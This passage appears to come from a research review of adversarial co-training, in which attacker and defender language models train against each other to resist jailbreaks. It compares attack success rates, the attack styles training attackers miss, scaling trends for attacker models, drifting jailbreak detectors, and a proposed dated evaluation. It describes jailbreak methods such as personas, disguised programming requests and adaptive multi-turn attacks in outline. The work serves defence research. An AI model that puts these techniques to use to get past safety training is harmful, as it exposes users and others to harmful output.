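| | DAN | 49.3% | 42.0% | 15% |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5-7B, 14B attacker | HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 75% |
| | DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% | 39% |

Readers can use the table to compare attacks on one system, but not to rank the systems, because two teams can get different results from the same attack on the same models. Two teams ran PAIR on both the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and Self-RedTeam's version of it. Liu and colleagues found a fall from 30.5% to 18.5%, a relative drop of 39%, while Paulus and colleagues found a fall from 45.0% to 37.2%, a relative drop of 17%.

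X-Teaming, from 2025, is the only attack in the table that is newer than the model it was used on, and Self-RedTeam's Qwen2.5-7B improved least against it. That may not be because the attack is new, since X-Teaming also uses GPT-4o to plan and attacks over several turns, while Self-RedTeam trains on single messages. The sample also seems small. Every X-Teaming rate that Liu and colleagues report is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 requests, so the fall from 88% to 80% would be four requests and could easily be chance. Their smaller Qwen model improved much more, from 88% to 62%.

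AdvGame's weakest result is on DAN, with Llama, where the score fell from 49.3% to 42.0%. If the test has 300 prompts, as the scores suggest, that fall is less than twice its standard error. This defender's extra caution toward prompts structured like jailbreaks evidently didn't extend to the structures common in DAN, so users had to put up with the caution without getting much protection from a different style of jailbreak.

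AdvGRPO's results are the easiest of the three to achieve, because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their defenders only on ready-made prompts, which could not adapt to the defender's responses. PAIR and TAP can adapt, but Paulus and colleagues ran them with default settings, and a determined attacker would redesign the method for the specific defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks adapted in this way got past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

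### What the loop's attacker is unlikely to find

An attacker in training can learn only from prompts it writes, so the defender gets no practice against attacks it never writes. Several parts of the design narrow the range of attacks the attacker writes.

The penalty for drift keeps the prompts of AdvGame's attacker readable, so it would almost never produce unreadable strings like GCG's. The defender still improved against GCG, but GCG's attack success rate remained about 25% on both models, compared with 7 to 13% for PAIR and TAP. Paulus and colleagues leave such strings to separate filters, but they did not test the defender with a filter.

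Rewards can rule out readable attacks as well. AdvGRPO sets the attacker's prompt score to zero when its text contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, because these usually mean that the attacker has started to answer the harmful request itself. This also gives the attacker less reason to try disguising a request as a programming task. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, one such attack worked on the original RR defender 68.5% of the time, while no other familiar kind worked more than 4% of the time. A check against one kind of cheating may therefore leave the defender with no practice against an unusually effective kind of attack.

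Some systems restrict the attacker to one family of attacks. The loop in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, presented at ICML 2026, searches only for personas, the characters that a user asks the model to play. It then trains the model to make the same safety decision whatever the persona. This is a reasonable way to fix a known weakness, but success against new personas would be little evidence that the model can resist attacks that don't use one.

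The attacker's own ability sets another limit. Wang and colleagues first tried an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker, which succeeded on only 8% of requests after the first round. A reasoning model of the same size, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reached 52%. More parameters did not always help, since the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 78% and the 32-billion-parameter one 73%. Qwen2.5-7B is also the attacker in several of the Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO runs, so those defenders may have trained against a fairly weak attacker.

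These limits suggest that a defender's gains should shrink as an attack gets further from what its training attacker usually writes. The AdvGame results on GCG fit this, as does AdvGRPO's smaller improvement on DAN, which Bullwinkel and colleagues tentatively attribute to diversity collapse. Paulus and colleagues' tests of Self-RedTeam's Qwen model don't fit. GCG's success rate fell from 61.6% to 23.4%, slightly lower than against AdvGame's own defender, while the rate for PAIR, which is much closer to what Self-RedTeam's attacker writes, only fell to 37.2%. Distance is therefore a rough guide at best, and nobody has a way to measure it before running the attack.

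### Evidence that protection does transfer

Defences learned from self-generated attacks transfer to known methods, though unevenly. AdvGame's defenders never trained on PAIR or TAP, but the success rates of both methods fell by roughly three quarters or more. Both methods follow each refusal with a new attempt, so a defender that had only memorised certain phrases would probably have done much worse.

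EvoSafety, which keeps past attacks in a memory bank, resisted attack methods left out of its training library better than familiar ones on one model and worse on another. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* reports that left-out methods succeeded 6.2% of the time against the protected Qwen3-4B, and familiar ones 13.3%. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, left-out methods succeeded 12.5% of the time and familiar ones 3.8%. The two sets contain different attacks, and some attacks are stronger than others, so a low success rate for left-out methods doesn't necessarily mean that the defender generalises well.

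It is less clear that the attacker's learning produces the transfer. In AdvGame's Qwen experiment, DAN's success rate fell from 36.3% to 10.3% with the full system, and to 15.0% with an attacker that learned only to follow the output format. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from practice on disguised requests in general. The attacker's learning probably added something, but the remaining gap could be partly chance. Running PAIR, TAP and GCG on the version with the format-only attacker would be more informative, but Paulus and colleagues did not do this.

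Attackers can also find strategies that nobody gave them. In the second round, Wang and colleagues' attacker came up with one that closely resembled an advanced multi-turn attack not described in any of the ten source papers. Fictional scenarios and role-play made up about a quarter of its successful attacks in the first round but less than 5% in the second, when technical wording and indirect questions took their place. The attacker also improved against LLM-LAT, another hardened model outside the training loop, where its success rate rose from 39% before training to 57% after the first round and 60% after the second.

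This is some evidence that a loop can anticipate attacks developed elsewhere. But the original training data for the attacker's underlying model probably described many jailbreaks, and may have included this strategy even if it was new to the loop.

### Stronger models as attackers

Developers can replace the loop's attacker whenever a better model appears. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much difference this makes. They removed the refusals from 22 open models to use them as attackers, and tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with PAIR, TAP and two other methods. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of the first 50 HarmBench requests. They measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

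An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. A target's vulnerability depended on how its score compared with the attacker's. Attacks became gradually less successful as targets approached the strongest attacker's score of about 0.62, and the success rate dropped quickly for targets above it.

The researchers describe this with a separate curve for each target. They first transform each score and each success rate *p* with the logit function, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over all numbers. The model is then a straight line:

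$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = b + k\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \text{logit}(m_A) - \text{logit}(m_T)$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_T$ are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, so δ is the capability gap. The constant *k* is the slope, and *b* gives the success rate when the two are equally capable. A target with unusually thorough safety training has a low *b*.

The gap δ changes as attackers improve, even if the defender stays the same. For a defender that scores 0.62, δ is −0.49 against an attacker that scores 0.50, zero against one that also scores 0.62, and +0.90 against one that scores 0.80. A defender can therefore become less safe without any new attack method, because people can run old methods with better models. Panfilov and colleagues point out that better open models put existing systems at risk in this way.

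The capability study gives a reason to interpret low attack success rates in a training loop with caution. A defender may block nearly every attack because it has become safer, or because its attacker isn't capable enough to test it. In Self-RedTeam, the two players share weights, so by design there is no capability gap between them. AdvGRPO's better defender trained against an attacker with twice its parameters, and the study gives some support to that choice.

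The study also offers an argument for automated attackers. Human testers don't improve with each generation of models, and Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attacks will become less effective as target models improve. If so, a loop that uses a current model as the attacker may become a better test than human testers.

These trends are correlations, though, and newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than expected from their scores, so safety training can evidently outweigh a gap in ability. The researchers left these models out of the fit for target vulnerability. The study also covers only natural-language attacks in which the user makes the request directly. With prompt injection, Google's researchers suspected the reverse, that a more capable Gemini had become easier to mislead.

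It is also unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computing power. Panfilov and colleagues cite Howe and colleagues, who studied adversarial training at different scales and concluded that attackers' gains outpace defenders'. A developer has to protect against every method at once because an attacker needs only one that works.

### Repairing a defence after a new attack appears

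If no defender resists every attack invented later, how quickly a defender can be repaired matters a great deal. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using dated attacks. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, mostly from public collections and archived copies of a website where users voted on jailbreaks. They trained a detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged.

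Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks that the filter missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A filter can therefore become outdated within months, although this one still caught most attacks.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on new prompts, using its own classifications as the labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% over the whole period, and it worked as well as having people label all the earlier prompts. It worked because most new jailbreaks resembled recent ones, so the detector could recognise a slightly changed attack, and training on that attack helped it recognise the next change.

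The same method fails when an attack is so different that the detector labels it harmless, because retraining then reinforces the mistake. For those cases, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that separates the possible jailbreak from the request inside it, attaches the jailbreak to other known harmful requests, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of attacks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some automated attacks that the detector had missed. They think the monitor's false alarms make it better suited to alerting human analysts than to supplying training labels.

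The result only partly carries over to co-trained defenders. The test used a separate detector and general-purpose jailbreaks written by people, and it assumed that the attackers didn't know about the detector. Attackers who could test their prompts against it might have made it outdated much sooner. The researchers also sampled many of the jailbreaks according to their popularity on the website, so the data reflect which attacks were popular as well as which were new.

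Fast repair also depends on how much a developer can do with the first few examples of an attack. Peng and colleagues found that machine-written variations on a single example helped their guard model resist modified attacks. But their method works only after somebody has found an example, and they list real-time detection among the problems that still need work.

After EvoSafety's helper was trained further on the held-out attack methods, the success rates of older methods stayed within half a point of their previous values on all three protected models. This simulated repair therefore didn't reopen old weaknesses. However, the experiment gives little indication of how many days a real repair would take, because the methods were already available and were extracted with a ready-made pipeline.

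### A test with a cut-off date

A direct test of whether co-training prepares a defender for later inventions would have to keep the defender and the attacks apart in time:

1. Researchers train several defenders from the same model and freeze them on a known date. One trains against an adapting attacker, one against a frozen attacker and one on a fixed set of published jailbreaks. The original model serves as a baseline.
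2. Over the following year, people outside the team collect attack methods that appear after that date and discard close copies of older ones.
3. They run each method on every defender with the same number of attempts, and let it adapt to the defender's answers. Human raters check a sample, because evaluators make mistakes on unfamiliar answers.
4. They give the developers one example of each successful attack and record how many days pass before its success rate falls below an agreed level.
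5. Before and after each repair, they measure over-refusal on harmless prompts written in the same style as the attack.

All the defenders will probably do worse over the year, so the comparison between them matters more than any single success rate. If co-training prepares a model for new methods, the co-trained defender should keep its lead over the one trained on a fixed set of jailbreaks.

The testers would also need to separate the effect of new methods from that of stronger attacker models. Suppose an old method succeeds 10% of the time with last year's model as the attacker and 25% with this year's. A new method succeeds 40% of the time with this year's model. Then 15 of the extra 30 percentage points come from the better model and 15 from the better method. If the testers hadn't tried the old method with this year's model, they would credit the whole increase to the new method.

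Success rates and repair times belong together. If method *i* succeeds at a rate $s_i$ until the developers repair the defence after $t_i$ days, and attackers try it *n* times a day, the number of harmful answers is:

$$H = n \sum_i s_i\, t_i$$

Suppose attackers try a new method 100 times a day. A defender that the method beats 20% of the time gives 40 harmful answers if the repair takes two days, while one that it beats only 5% of the time gives 150 if the repair takes 30 days. The first defender is less robust but safer because it is repaired sooner, and testing only frozen models would not show this. Over-refusal should be measured after each repair, because the repair must not work by refusing everything that looks similar to the attack.

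The number of methods limits what such a test can prove, however many requests the test uses for each method. If a defender resists all of ten new methods, the true share of new methods that would beat it could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it resists all of 30, that upper bound falls to about 10%. Both figures assume that the collected methods are a fair sample, which is doubtful because people publish attacks more readily when they work.

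Researchers could run a simpler version without waiting a year, because some defenders are already frozen. Self-RedTeam's developers supplied the Qwen checkpoint that Paulus and colleagues tested in 2025, and anyone with access to it could test it against attacks that appeared later. This would measure attack success and over-refusal, but not repair time. Without matched defenders, it also could not show how much the adapting attacker had contributed.
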